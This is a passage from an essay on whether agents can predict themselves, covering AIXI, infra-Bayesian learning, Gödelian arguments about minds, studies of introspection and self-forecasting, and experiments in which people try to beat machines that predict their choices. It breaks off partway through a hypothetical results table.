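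The commenter added that an AI wouldn't need a perfect self-model to improve itself. It could translate its own design into one that needed a thousandth of the computing power, or find the part that holds its goals and preserve it, without following many of these loops. The commenter saw little point in repairing AIXI if it breaks down when an agent isn't far larger than what it models, and suggested studying how agents find good simplifications. The *Strange Loops* author largely shared this intuition and thought that better arguments probably existed in work on unrealisability, where none of an agent's hypotheses is exactly true, but didn't set them out.

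One such argument is that an approximate model may be confidently wrong instead of slightly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant point out that many guarantees about learning fail when the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the planner runs late on half of all mornings, at random, but considers only two hypotheses, that it runs late on 10 per cent of mornings or on 90 per cent. Each late morning multiplies the odds on "90 per cent" by nine, and each punctual morning divides them by nine. After 55 late mornings and 45 punctual ones, the odds are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of a hypothesis that is badly wrong. A run of punctual mornings can then make the planner just as sure of the other hypothesis. More data doesn't fix this, just as it didn't fix Dewey's button-pressing agent. But the same thing would happen if the two hypotheses were about rain, so this argument doesn't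 show that the self is a special case.

Opponents can also turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a program's model of itself is wrong about one kind of request in a thousand. If requests arrive at random, the error hardly matters, but someone who discovers it can send that kind of request every time. In logical induction, traders exploit errors in this way, and the theory guarantees only that none of them can profit without limit. Some agents, such as one that plans deliveries, may never meet such an opponent. For those that do, the danger depends on how easily the opponent can find the error and how quickly the agent can correct it.

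A better reason to treat the self separately is that an agent's reasoning about itself can change the outcome it is reasoning about, as when the planner's forecast of its own search makes it search less thoroughly. With the two bills, the agent's reasoning leads it to take the five, which makes its claim about the ten true in the only sense its logic allows. Because it never takes the ten, it never sees evidence of what the ten would have been worth. A more accurate self-model wouldn't help, because the fault lies in how the agent uses its self-model to compare acts.

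The commenter is probably right about most practical self-models, and neither Löb's theorem nor the halting theorem prevents a rough self-model from being useful. The objection is weaker as advice about theory, because a theory of good simplifications would still have to explain how an agent should compare actions it knows it won't take.

### Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

The planner with two hypotheses went wrong because each specified an exact probability. It would have done better with the vaguer but true hypothesis that its chance of running late was between 10 and 90 per cent. Infra-Bayesianism develops this idea into a theory of learning and choice. Vanessa Kosoy, who created it with Alex Appel, said on the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2021) that its purpose is to deal with unrealisability in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards.

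*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* defines a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the property "every other bit is a 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions that make alternate bits 0, whatever they predict about the rest. A learner can discover and use this property even if the remaining bits come from a process too complicated for it to model. The sets must be convex, which means any weighted average of two distributions in a set is also in the set. Philosophers and statisticians had studied such sets long before, under the name "credal sets".

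The agent chooses the act with the best worst case. Suppose an extra van costs 20 dollars, and running late without one costs 100. If the planner's hypothesis is that its chance of running late is at most 30 per cent, going without the van could cost up to 30 dollars on average, so it books the van. If the limit were 10 per cent, the worst average cost would be 10 dollars, so it would go without. The planner's chance of running late may change from day to day as it reacts to its own forecasts, but the hypothesis remains true as long as the chance stays within the limit.

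An agent that updates every distribution in a set after each observation may abandon a plan it had good reason to make, because the worst case can change. An infra-Bayesian agent deals with this by also keeping track of how well it would have done if events had gone differently.

In this theory, a learner has to meet a correspondingly modest standard. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among options whose results are only partly predictable. It compares the learner with an agent that already knows the right set but not what will happen within it. In the van example, that agent would pay 20 dollars every morning, so a good learner's average cost should fall to about 20 dollars or less. The learner doesn't have to do as well as someone who knows in advance which mornings will run late. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks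 for learning methods whose shortfall has a guaranteed limit for every hypothesis in a given class.

One of the agent's sets must still contain the truth. This is easier to satisfy than AIXI's requirement of an exactly correct hypothesis, but very wide sets make the agent too cautious. A planner that allows its chance of running late to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent can never be wrong about that chance, but it will book an extra van every day.

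## Do human learning algorithms escape the limit?

If a friend tells Ann that she will order the soup, she can order the fish instead. People can behave like CONTRARY, the agent that reads its own forecast and does the opposite, and this suggests a short argument that human learners share its limit:

1. Human learning is computable, so some program could in principle reproduce everything a human learner does.
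2. If a computable learner always acts against the forecasts it consults, no method can reliably give it a correct forecast of a definite act in time.
3. People can consult forecasts of their own acts and act against them.
4. So no method of self-prediction works for every person who might use it.

This conclusion leaves room for people who know themselves very well. Most of the dispute has been about step 1.

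### Is human learning computable?

In one sense, human learning almost has to be computable. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. If a person can sense only finitely many different signals and make only finitely many different movements in each second, a finite list could hold the person's response to every possible series of signals, and a program could look up the responses. The list would be far too long to store, but computability doesn't depend on size. So the claim that human learning is uncomputable has to be about the method people would follow if they had unlimited time and memory.

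Chance events in the brain would not make much difference. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that tossing a fair coin doesn't let a program reliably solve problems that ordinary programs can't. A source of answers outside the brain could help. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an online essay, limits its claim about the halting problem to closed computable systems, and people are not closed systems. People who found a halting oracle could copy down its answers, but a robot with a camera could do the same.

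*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft by the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, points out that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is uncomputable. No such argument is as widely accepted as the halting theorem. The lack of one doesn't prove that cognition is computable, but it puts the burden of proof on those who deny it.

Cyan, the commenter who found the Cartesian boundary in AIXI, relied on step 1 to defend Solomonoff induction. Cyan argued that if people could learn facts that Solomonoff induction can't, human learning would have to be uncomputable. This inference is weaker than it looks, because Solomonoff induction's guarantee lets it do worse than a computable predictor by roughly the length of that predictor's program, in bits. Nobody knows how long a program for human learning would be, but the human genome alone takes up about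 six billion bits. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.99 to all experience ending when the anvil lands, and Solomonoff induction gives it 0.001. If the person is right, Solomonoff induction does about ten bits worse, which is well within what the guarantee allows. The guarantee covers long series of predictions, and death is a single event, so a person could be right about the anvil and Solomonoff induction badly wrong even though human learning is computable.

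### Could the mind be a halting oracle?

Some writers reject step 1. Mind Matters (2018), an outlet of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, describes Jonathan Bartlett's proposal to model the human mind as a halting oracle. It also reports the common objection that people can't tell whether a loop will stop when the answer depends on an unsolved mathematical problem. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. A short program can search for an odd perfect number and stop if it finds one. After centuries of study, mathematicians still don't know whether that program stops.

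No finite list of successes could establish even the weaker claim that people can solve more halting problems than any program can. If people correctly judged whether each of 10,000 difficult programs halts, a program could store those answers and do just as well. Showing that the mind exceeds every program would require a general argument about what people could do on an unlimited number of programs.

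Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar successors. They remark that humans show that general intelligence is possible without a halting oracle. This assumes that brains are not oracles, so it wouldn't persuade Bartlett. It is useful instead as advice to designers. No program can compute AIXI's choices, but if brains obey ordinary physics, an agent can be generally intelligent without exceeding what programs can compute.

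### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Bartlett's position needs a general argument, which the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 in "Minds, Machines and Gödel". (He is not the Lucas who traced the origins of the halting problem.) For any machine that proves theorems of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct a sentence G that in effect means "This machine never proves G." If the machine proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which contradicts G. So the machine never proves G, and G is therefore true. Lucas argued that a person can see that G is true although the machine can't prove it. Since the same argument applies to every such machine, he concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

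Hilary Putnam had already replied to this kind of argument in 1960. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning proves only that if the machine is consistent, G is true. The machine can prove that too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. This may be easy for a small machine with familiar axioms, but Lucas's argument requires it for a machine that can do everything a human mathematician can. Such a machine would probably be too complicated for anyone to check.

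Mathematicians can't rely on a feeling of certainty either. Gottlob Frege thought he had founded arithmetic on evident logical principles, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems, so if people are machines that sometimes contradict themselves, it doesn't apply to the whole set of their assertions. If a person is a consistent machine, the theorem implies that the person can't prove their own consistency.

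In a 1962 reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Anyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. A person can therefore be unable to consistently assert a truth that others assert easily, a position Lucas thought only machines were in, though this doesn't show that Lucas is a machine.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a version that avoids Putnam's objection. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a huge machine and find it consistent. Slightly simplified, a mathematician reasons as follows:

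1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is the same as that of some machine F.
2. I am certain that my reasoning leads only to truths. So F proves only truths.
3. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F." On my supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ also proves only truths.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
5. I reached step 4 by my own reasoning from the supposition that I am F. So F′, which contains both, can reach it too, and proves its own Gödel sentence.
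6. No consistent system can do that. So I am not F.

David Chalmers answered in 1995 that step 2 causes the problem. A reasoner who is certain that all its reasoning is sound can derive a contradiction from that certainty, whether or not it is a machine. The argument therefore gives a mathematician no more reason to deny being F than to give up the certainty. Löb's theorem creates the same problem for the planner that tries to prove its own proofs reliable. Chalmers's diagnosis seems right, and it limits self-models regardless of computability. People can trust their own reasoning in most cases, but they can't coherently be certain that it is always sound.

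Penrose also needed a physical process that no program can simulate. He looked for one in a future theory of quantum gravity, and thought its effects might occur inside nerve cells. No experiment has shown the brain doing anything uncomputable, and it is hard to see how one could, since a program can reproduce any finite set of results.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that the human mind can never solve, or both are true.

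Suppose a machine F produces exactly the mathematics that people could ever come to know, given unlimited time. People can't know what is false, so everything F produces is true, and F is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, F never produces a proof of its own consistency. The statement that F is consistent is true, but no human could ever prove it. Logicians can translate this statement into a problem about whole numbers.

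Gödel favoured the first option, but he claimed only to have shown that one of them holds. He also allowed that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist. People might even find it, but they could never know with mathematical certainty that it was correct and equivalent to their intuition.

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf drew a similar conclusion from Lucas's argument, that perhaps a person is a machine but can't find out which one. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that this position is coherent. Under standard assumptions about knowledge of arithmetic, a machine can know that it is some machine without knowing its own program.

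This result is consistent with Kleene's theorem, which lets a program obtain its own text, because "knowing" here includes being certain that everything one knows is true. Suppose a scanner produced a perfect program of Ann's brain. She could usefully read the program, run it and test it against her behaviour, but she couldn't prove, in the way she proves theorems, both that it is hers and that its mathematical conclusions are all correct.

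### Would an uncomputable mind escape?

Even if Penrose is right that people can do things no program can, they would still have CONTRARY's problem, because the diagonal proof also covers a halting oracle that the agent can consult. If Ann's mind contained an oracle that told her she would order the soup, she could order the fish. The bookmaker can pay people to defy their forecasts whether or not their brains are computable. The argument about self-prediction therefore doesn't need step 1, and Lucas and Penrose's objection doesn't refute it.

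Computability matters more for what people can learn about the rest of the world. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) concludes that no computable learning algorithm can learn all computable data, because every computable predictor has a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. If human learning is computable, each person has such a sequence too. An uncomputable mind could learn to predict every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

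This limit would rarely matter in practice. To print the sequence that Ann can't learn, a program would have to simulate Ann's learning in full. Ordinary sequences, such as bus times and the weather, don't depend on a simulation of the person predicting them. Other people sometimes come closer to simulating Ann. A rival who knows her well may guess her next move at cards and prepare for it, but the rival has only a rough model of her, and Ann can change her play when she notices.

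### MacKay on forecasts that a person reads

Step 3 assumes a person who wants to defy a forecast. Donald MacKay, a physicist who turned to brain research, tried to do without that assumption in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960). He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that a scientist has a complete description of it. He asked whether the scientist could produce a forecast of a person's choice that the person would be bound to accept.

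Suppose the scientist works out that Ann will order the soup, on the assumption that nobody tells her. If she reads the forecast and believes it, her brain is in a different state from the one the scientist described, because a new belief is a change in the brain. The forecast no longer describes the brain that will make the choice. The scientist can correct for this by looking for a forecast that would be true if Ann believed it. Suppose there is one:

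| What Ann does with the forecast "soup" | What she orders |
|---|---|
| Believes it | Soup |
| Rejects it | Fish |

Ann is right if she believes the forecast, and also right if she rejects it, because she then orders the fish. She therefore has no unconditional reason to accept it, although an observer who knows whether she will believe it can predict her order perfectly. MacKay concluded that her choice is logically indeterminate for her until she makes it, even if physics determines it. He thought this left room for free will in a mechanical brain.

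The corrected forecast is a fixed point, like the delivery planner's forecast of 60 minutes. MacKay adds that the person who reads such a forecast needn't accept it. His argument covers agreeable people as well as contrary ones, but it establishes less than the proof about CONTRARY. Ann's forecast can be right, and she can sensibly rely on it, but she wouldn't have been mistaken to reject it.

In "Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life" (1968), Alvin Goldman imagines a man who finds a library book that correctly describes his life, including what he does after reading it, because its author took the effects of reading into account. The story is consistent, so reading a forecast of one's own acts doesn't have to make it false. But if the man is determined to do the opposite of whatever the next page states, and is able to, the author can't fill that page truthfully.

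MacKay's argument also works better for complete descriptions of the brain than for particular acts. Believing a forecast changes the brain, so a full description of Ann's brain can't be true both if she believes it and if she doesn't. But many acts don't depend on the belief. If Ann is allergic to fish and the menu offers only soup and fish, she will order the soup whether or not she believes a forecast that she will, so she would be wrong to reject it. The physicist Peter Landsberg was among the critics who disputed the step from MacKay's reasoning to free will. An observer in the next room may know what Ann will do, and she doesn't have another possible future just because she wouldn't be bound to accept the observer's forecast if she read it.

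### Troubles that people share with AIXI

A commenter in the LessWrong debate about AIXI's games with Omega argued that any problem AIXI has in reasoning about itself is either one that people also have or much like one it has in reasoning about other things. In one game, Omega offers the large prize only if the robot's memory contains a fixed, simple program. The commenter wrote that people can't turn their brains into a static set of commands by force of will, or stop them from giving off heat. People would therefore lose both of the games that Nate Soares designed to expose AIXItl's failings.

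Soares replied that "humans can't do X" is no reason to stop caring about X. He was asking whether AIXI is an ideal, and he is right that an ideal agent should win the game in which Omega measures heat, whether or not people can. The comparison with people is a stronger objection to a different claim, that people already have a way of learning about themselves as physical objects and AI researchers only have to discover it.

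Another participant disputed that people would lose, because a player could lie in ice water or take a sedative, and Omega could verify the effect. People often deal with their own limits this way. They can't edit their thoughts directly, but they know that the brain is physical and can use the outside world to change it. AIXItl could work out that pouring coolant on its computer lowers the temperature, but under its planning formula it would still assume that it will go on choosing the best act afterwards, however cold the computer gets.

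The anonymous AIXI specialist whose comments Bensinger posted said that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but that people can't grasp every detail of their minds either, and that full self-understanding seems impossible for any agent. The specialist acknowledged having no formal version of this claim but wondered whether Gödel's theorem might lead to one.

The claim is too strong, because Kleene's theorem shows that even a small program can have a complete description of itself. People could perhaps have one too, stored outside their heads. Common estimates put the number of connections in a human brain at around 100 trillion. At one byte each, the list would take up 100 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. One byte is probably not enough to describe a connection, but the obstacle is measurement and storage, not logic. The specialist is surely right, though, that people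 can't hold all of that in mind at once. Gödel's theorem adds only a narrower limit, on proofs of one's own consistency, and doesn't limit knowledge of how one works.

### What people can imagine and AIXI can't

Despite the shared limit, people can represent a change in their own way of choosing, which AIXI can't do. They can ask what they would do if they were drunk, bereaved or senile, and plan for it. Someone on the way to a party may leave her car keys at home because she expects to make a bad decision at midnight. She is treating her later choice as an event to predict, and AIXI's formula doesn't include predictions of this kind about its own later choices.

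She can think about her death in much the same way. She knows what happens to people under falling anvils, and she takes herself to be one of them. A participant in the LessWrong debate noted that this doesn't require a correct theory of the self. Before Soares pointed out that brains leak heat and can be scanned, the participant had believed that people affect the world only through fixed channels, but also that people can die.

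People can also consider that the universe might be uncomputable. Soares wrote that he could imagine evidence convincing him of it, and took this as a sign that Solomonoff induction is not an idealisation of what he does when he reasons. One example is a box that correctly answers every halting question. No program can generate the box's answers, so AIXI gives no weight to a world that contains it. A person can describe the box in a sentence and test it on programs whose behaviour is already known. After 1,000 right answers, she might start to trust its answer on whether a program searching for an odd perfect number ever halts.

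She can do this because her hypothesis doesn't have to generate every observation. "The box is always right" is a constraint that fixes the box's answers in the cases she can work out and leaves the others open. Each of AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, has to give probabilities for all its percepts. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are closer to hers in this respect, and a logical inductor can assign a probability to a sentence about an uncomputable object.

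She can have a thought that AIXI can't, but it may give her little practical advantage in predicting the box. If the way she draws conclusions about the box is computable, one of AIXI's hypotheses makes the same predictions as she does, without containing a real oracle. Over a long series of questions, AIXI would then predict the box nearly as well as she does, or better.

Her ability to plan for her own failures matters more, and its origin is less clear. It may arise because people learn about themselves by learning about each other. A commenter called matheist proposed putting several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, and connecting them so each could see the others' observations and rewards. Matheist thought that after some years one of them might develop a model of the world that contained itself as a physical agent. An opponent had already argued that a duplicate would not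 help, because AIXItl has no room among its hypotheses for a full model of itself or of its twin. People have no room for a full model of their neighbours either, but they manage with a rough one and apply it to themselves.

Education also seems to play a part. Another participant compared agents like AIXI to people who grow up believing in a soul that outlives the body and have to learn otherwise. On this view, such an agent can learn that it is part of the world, but has to build that model from nothing. The comparison leaves out AIXI's planning formula, which stays the same however much the agent learns.

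Built-in drives may explain much of people's caution. Damaging the body hurts, whatever a person believes about the soul. One commenter asked what the equivalent would be for AIXI, and observed that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because its beliefs otherwise made death look like a short cut to heaven. If pain and fear keep people from destroying their own bodies, their survival is only weak evidence that they have a better way of learning about themselves than AIXI has. An individual learner can't develop such drives the way evolution did, over millions of years and a great many deaths.

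The human ability also has limits. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue published on LessWrong, Bensinger grants to some extent that people too are bad at predicting changes to themselves that they have never tried. A reader went further in a comment, arguing that people grasp death no more deeply than AIXI does. Small children ignore mortal dangers, and many adults expect an afterlife. The comparison fairly describes what people often believe, but adults who expect an afterlife can still understand the hypothesis that death is the end, argue about it, change their minds, and make a will in case it is true.

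No one knows how the brain lets people think of themselves as mortal objects. One participant in the debate observed that people can't inspect all of their own understanding, so having this ability doesn't reveal the method behind it. A programmer who wanted to copy the method couldn't learn it by asking people how they do it.

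## How accurate are people's models of themselves?

People often can't explain correctly how they made even a simple choice. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which pair was best. Of the 52 participants, 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, according to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. When the researchers asked directly whether position had influenced the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

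From this and similar experiments, Nisbett and Wilson concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, using general beliefs about why anyone would choose such a thing. Diagonalisation doesn't cause this error, because the choice had already been made and no explanation could change it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the error comes from how the mind is built, because whatever produces a choice keeps no record that people can consult when they explain it.

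Early critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed a related experiment and found that its participants had some access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) returns to the stockings and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be able to detect. Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a similar objection in 2014. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. She will end up with the rightmost pair without considering position, so she is correct to deny that position was one of her reasons. She would still be wrong to say that the last pair had a finer knit.

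Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, or about 26 per cent counting those they only later said they had noticed. When they missed a swap, their explanations were as detailed and confident as those for real choices, and some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were afraid to say so.

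The effect, called choice blindness, also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Limited memory probably explains part of the effect, since few people memorise a stranger's face or the taste of a jam, but it doesn't explain why people give a confident reason instead of admitting they don't remember. Nothing important depended on these choices, so people may keep better track of their reasons for taking a job or buying a house.

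### Forecasts of one's own conduct

People plan using forecasts of their own behaviour, so a wrong forecast may do more harm than a wrong explanation of a past choice. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their theses.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
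| Students' forecast | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

In a study by Buehler and his co-authors, only about 30 per cent of students finished an academic task within the time they had forecast. The researchers found the same optimism about other academic tasks and everyday ones, but people did not underestimate how long others would take. *Backward planning*, a later article, cites studies that found the bias in personal, academic and paid work.

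Most people know that similar tasks took them longer in the past, but when they make a forecast, they imagine the steps of the present plan and pay little attention to that experience. In one of the 1994 experiments, the optimism disappeared when participants had to relate their past experience to the current task. Participants already had the information and could use it with little effort, so the error seems to come from how people plan and not from a lack of memory or time.

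The students' error doesn't look like a diagonal failure either. It was a steady bias in one direction, and adding 22 days to each forecast would have made the average forecast almost exactly right, whereas no correction works for CONTRARY, the agent that reverses its own forecast. The correction might work less well if a student who expected to need 56 days started later as a result, but there could still be a forecast that came true after the student had reacted to it.

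### When acquaintances know better

Other people can judge some of a person's traits better than that person can. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people would be better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to worry, and that others would be better judges of traits that people strongly want to have or avoid, such as intelligence. She collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, their friends and strangers, and compared them with tests and observed behaviour. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, friends were the best judges of intelligence, and all three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness.

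Vazire writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to the facts. Some people rated themselves too high and others too low, so vanity was not the main problem. Close friends were often more generous than people were to themselves, but they gave higher ratings to those who really were more intelligent or better-looking.

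Studies of how well people know their own everyday behaviour have had mixed results. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, compared ratings with a record of what people did each day. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Vazire sums up this and later work as showing that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison, including how assertive they would be in a laboratory.

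A friend knows far less about Ann than Ann does and doesn't think any faster. If the friend still judges her intelligence more accurately, Ann's error can't be mainly due to a lack of information or computing power. Part of the friends' advantage may be statistical, because averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their mistakes. The rest probably comes from Ann's stake in the answer and from how seldom she watches herself from outside. Friends would also have an advantage, by the diagonal argument, if Ann could read forecasts of her behaviour and wanted to defy them, but in these studies she saw no forecasts and had no reason to defy any.

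### Why might a simplified self-model be useful?

A self-model can leave out most details and still help its owner act. To move an arm, the brain needs to track where the arm is and how it will respond, but it doesn't need a description of every muscle fibre. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, proposed in his attention schema theory that the brain controls attention in the same way, using a rough model of what it is attending to and how strongly. Attention here means working harder on some signals than on others, such as one voice in a noisy room.

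This model leaves out neurons and competing signals, and represents attention more simply as a mind that takes hold of an object and knows it. Graziano argues that when people say they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what this model contains. They describe awareness as a private, non-physical presence because the model has no information about the physical mechanism. The description is inaccurate, but a model that included the mechanism would be slower and no better at directing attention.

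Taylor Webb, Hilary Kean and Graziano tested one consequence of the theory in 2016. They flashed a shape on a screen and sometimes followed it with another that kept people from noticing the first. The shape drew attention whether or not people were aware of it, but without awareness their attention was less stable and depended more on how bright the shape was. This fits the theory, since attention should still work without a model of it but be harder to control. Other explanations also fit. For example, a shape that people notice may leave a stronger trace in the brain, which could steady attention without any such model.

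In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained an artificial neural network to catch a falling ball that it could see clearly only through a small movable window. One version also received a map of the window's position. It learned the task, but its performance collapsed when the map was switched off. A version that never had the map learned poorly, although its other inputs contained enough information in principle. This supports the claim that a controller benefits from a model of its own attention. But the researchers supplied that model, and it was correct, so the result doesn't establish that brains build one or that a distorted one would work as well.

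Some philosophers also object that Graziano's theory addresses only why people say they have conscious experiences, not why they have them, which David Chalmers treats as separate questions. Graziano replies that once we have explained the belief, there is nothing more to explain. This dispute matters less for the accuracy of self-models than the first half of his theory, which is about control and could be right even if the theory is wrong about consciousness.

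### Machines that guess the next move

At Bell Laboratories in the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine that played matching pennies against people. The machine tried to match the player's choice, and the player tried to make it fail. Hagelbarger gave a practical motive in the abstract of his paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*: the telephone industry could use machines that adapt to changing demands.

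Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software. Shannon's is the simpler:

1. It notes whether the player won the round before last, whether the player then repeated that choice or switched, and whether the player won the last round. This gives eight possible situations.
2. For each situation, it remembers whether the player repeated or switched on the last two occasions.
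3. If the player did the same thing both times, it predicts that the player will do so again. Otherwise it guesses at random.

Suppose Ann won with heads, stayed with heads and lost. If she switched the last two times this happened, Shannon's machine predicts tails. Hagelbarger's machine used the same eight situations but kept a longer tally for each, and guessed at random in any situation where it had recently been losing. When the inventors connected the two machines, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches of 200 rounds, and Shannon's machine won every one, by 113 to 87 on average.

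Hagelbarger recorded 9,795 rounds between his machine and people, and the machine won 5,218 (53.3 per cent). This advantage is small, but chance would produce one as large less than once in ten billion such series. Breazu and colleagues also tried a program with a longer memory on a few people. It usually won, but they published no scores because the results varied too much between players.

Any of these people could have broken even in the long run by tossing a coin. They lost because people find it very hard to produce a random series unaided, and tend to fall into patterns when they try to avoid them. Satat set out to exploit this weakness in a later version, *Mind Reader*.

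These players wanted to defy a forecast but couldn't see it. Someone who knows the rules of Shannon's machine can calculate its forecast and then behave like CONTRARY. Whenever the machine has two matching entries for a situation, the player does the opposite and always wins. The entries now differ, so the machine guesses at random the next time that situation comes up. The player then repeats the latest entry, which wins half the time and gives the machine two matching entries again. This strategy earns 75 per cent of the points, but the player has to keep sixteen remembered moves up to date during the game. Few people can do that in their heads, so limited memory protects the machine from most players. A notebook would be enough to overcome this, but a program with a more elaborate model of its opponent, like the one in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy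 theory* (2019), would be much harder to follow even with one.

### A duel with a brain-reading computer

In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2015), Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues showed people forecasts of their own movements. Ten participants sat facing a light, with a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing the button with a foot while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. They could choose when to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that can begin more than a second before a spontaneous movement.

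In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a program on the recordings to detect coming movements. In the second stage, the program turned the light red whenever it detected one. Before the third stage, the researchers told participants about the program and asked them to move unpredictably. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by members of the same team, gives the approximate results, and the last row of the table follows from the others.

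| Outcome | Random red lights | Predicted red lights |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Pressed after it turned red | very rare | 20% |
| Began to move but stopped in time | very rare | 15% |
| Red light without visible movement | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 3 |

The figures for predicted red lights cover both the second and third stages, so knowing about the program seems to have helped participants little. The timing of the light mattered far more. If it turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active, participants almost never moved. If it turned red later, they began to move anyway, though they could sometimes stop before reaching the button. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds for this point of no return. Results from a computer model in *Simulating the point of no return in human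 volitional action* (2025) suggest that the point of no return comes from the way motor circuits reinforce their own activity, which would make it a consequence of how the brain is built.

Players of this game do best by acting as CONTRARY does. A green light amounts to a forecast that the player won't press, and the player wins by pressing. When the light turns red, the forecast is that the player will press, and it is best not to. People could defy the red light if it came early enough, but if it came too late, they had no time to act on the forecast and it was right.

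To check whether the early red lights were real predictions, the researchers left the light green in 40 per cent of the predicted cases and silently recorded the time of the prediction. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement. On similar occasions when the light did turn red, participants had presumably been about to move and had cancelled in time. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a silent trial always continued until the participant pressed the button, so even a false alarm was followed by a press. However, a second brain signal indicated that participants were preparing to move in at least some of the doubtful cases.

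More recently, researchers compared recordings from 15 people in the seconds before a button press with recordings from similar periods when they waited for a picture to change by itself. With this comparison, a program could recognise a coming press no earlier than about 100 milliseconds before it happened. The slow signal may therefore show that a movement is becoming more likely, long before the brain is committed to it. If so, some participants in the duel who cancelled a movement had not yet decided to make it.

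People might also try to beat such a program by hiding the signal it relies on. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) had participants press a pedal 300 times, showed them the size of the readiness potential after every press, and asked them to find a mental strategy that kept it low. Among the 19 people whose data they analysed, they found no evidence that anyone could do this on purpose. More training might produce a different result, but for now it seems much easier to defy a forecast than to hide the signal it is based on.

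### An experiment that would bear on the limit

These errors neither prove nor refute the logical limit on self-prediction, which is a theorem that no experiment can test. The limit would hold even if every student finished on the forecast day, and people could guess wrongly about stockings without any diagonal argument. Experiments can still test whether people can consult a forecast and reliably act against it, as the proof about CONTRARY requires, and how much warning they need to do so.

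A player could choose left or right in several hundred timed rounds while a program trained on the player's earlier choices records a forecast before each one. The player would be rewarded for defying the forecast in some rounds and for matching it in others, and would be told which before the round begins. The program would sometimes hide its forecast and sometimes display it, either two seconds or a tenth of a second before the player has to move. The table gives made-up but plausible results for a program that predicts slightly better than chance when its forecast is hidden.

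| Forecast | Player earns money by | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | defying it | 55% |
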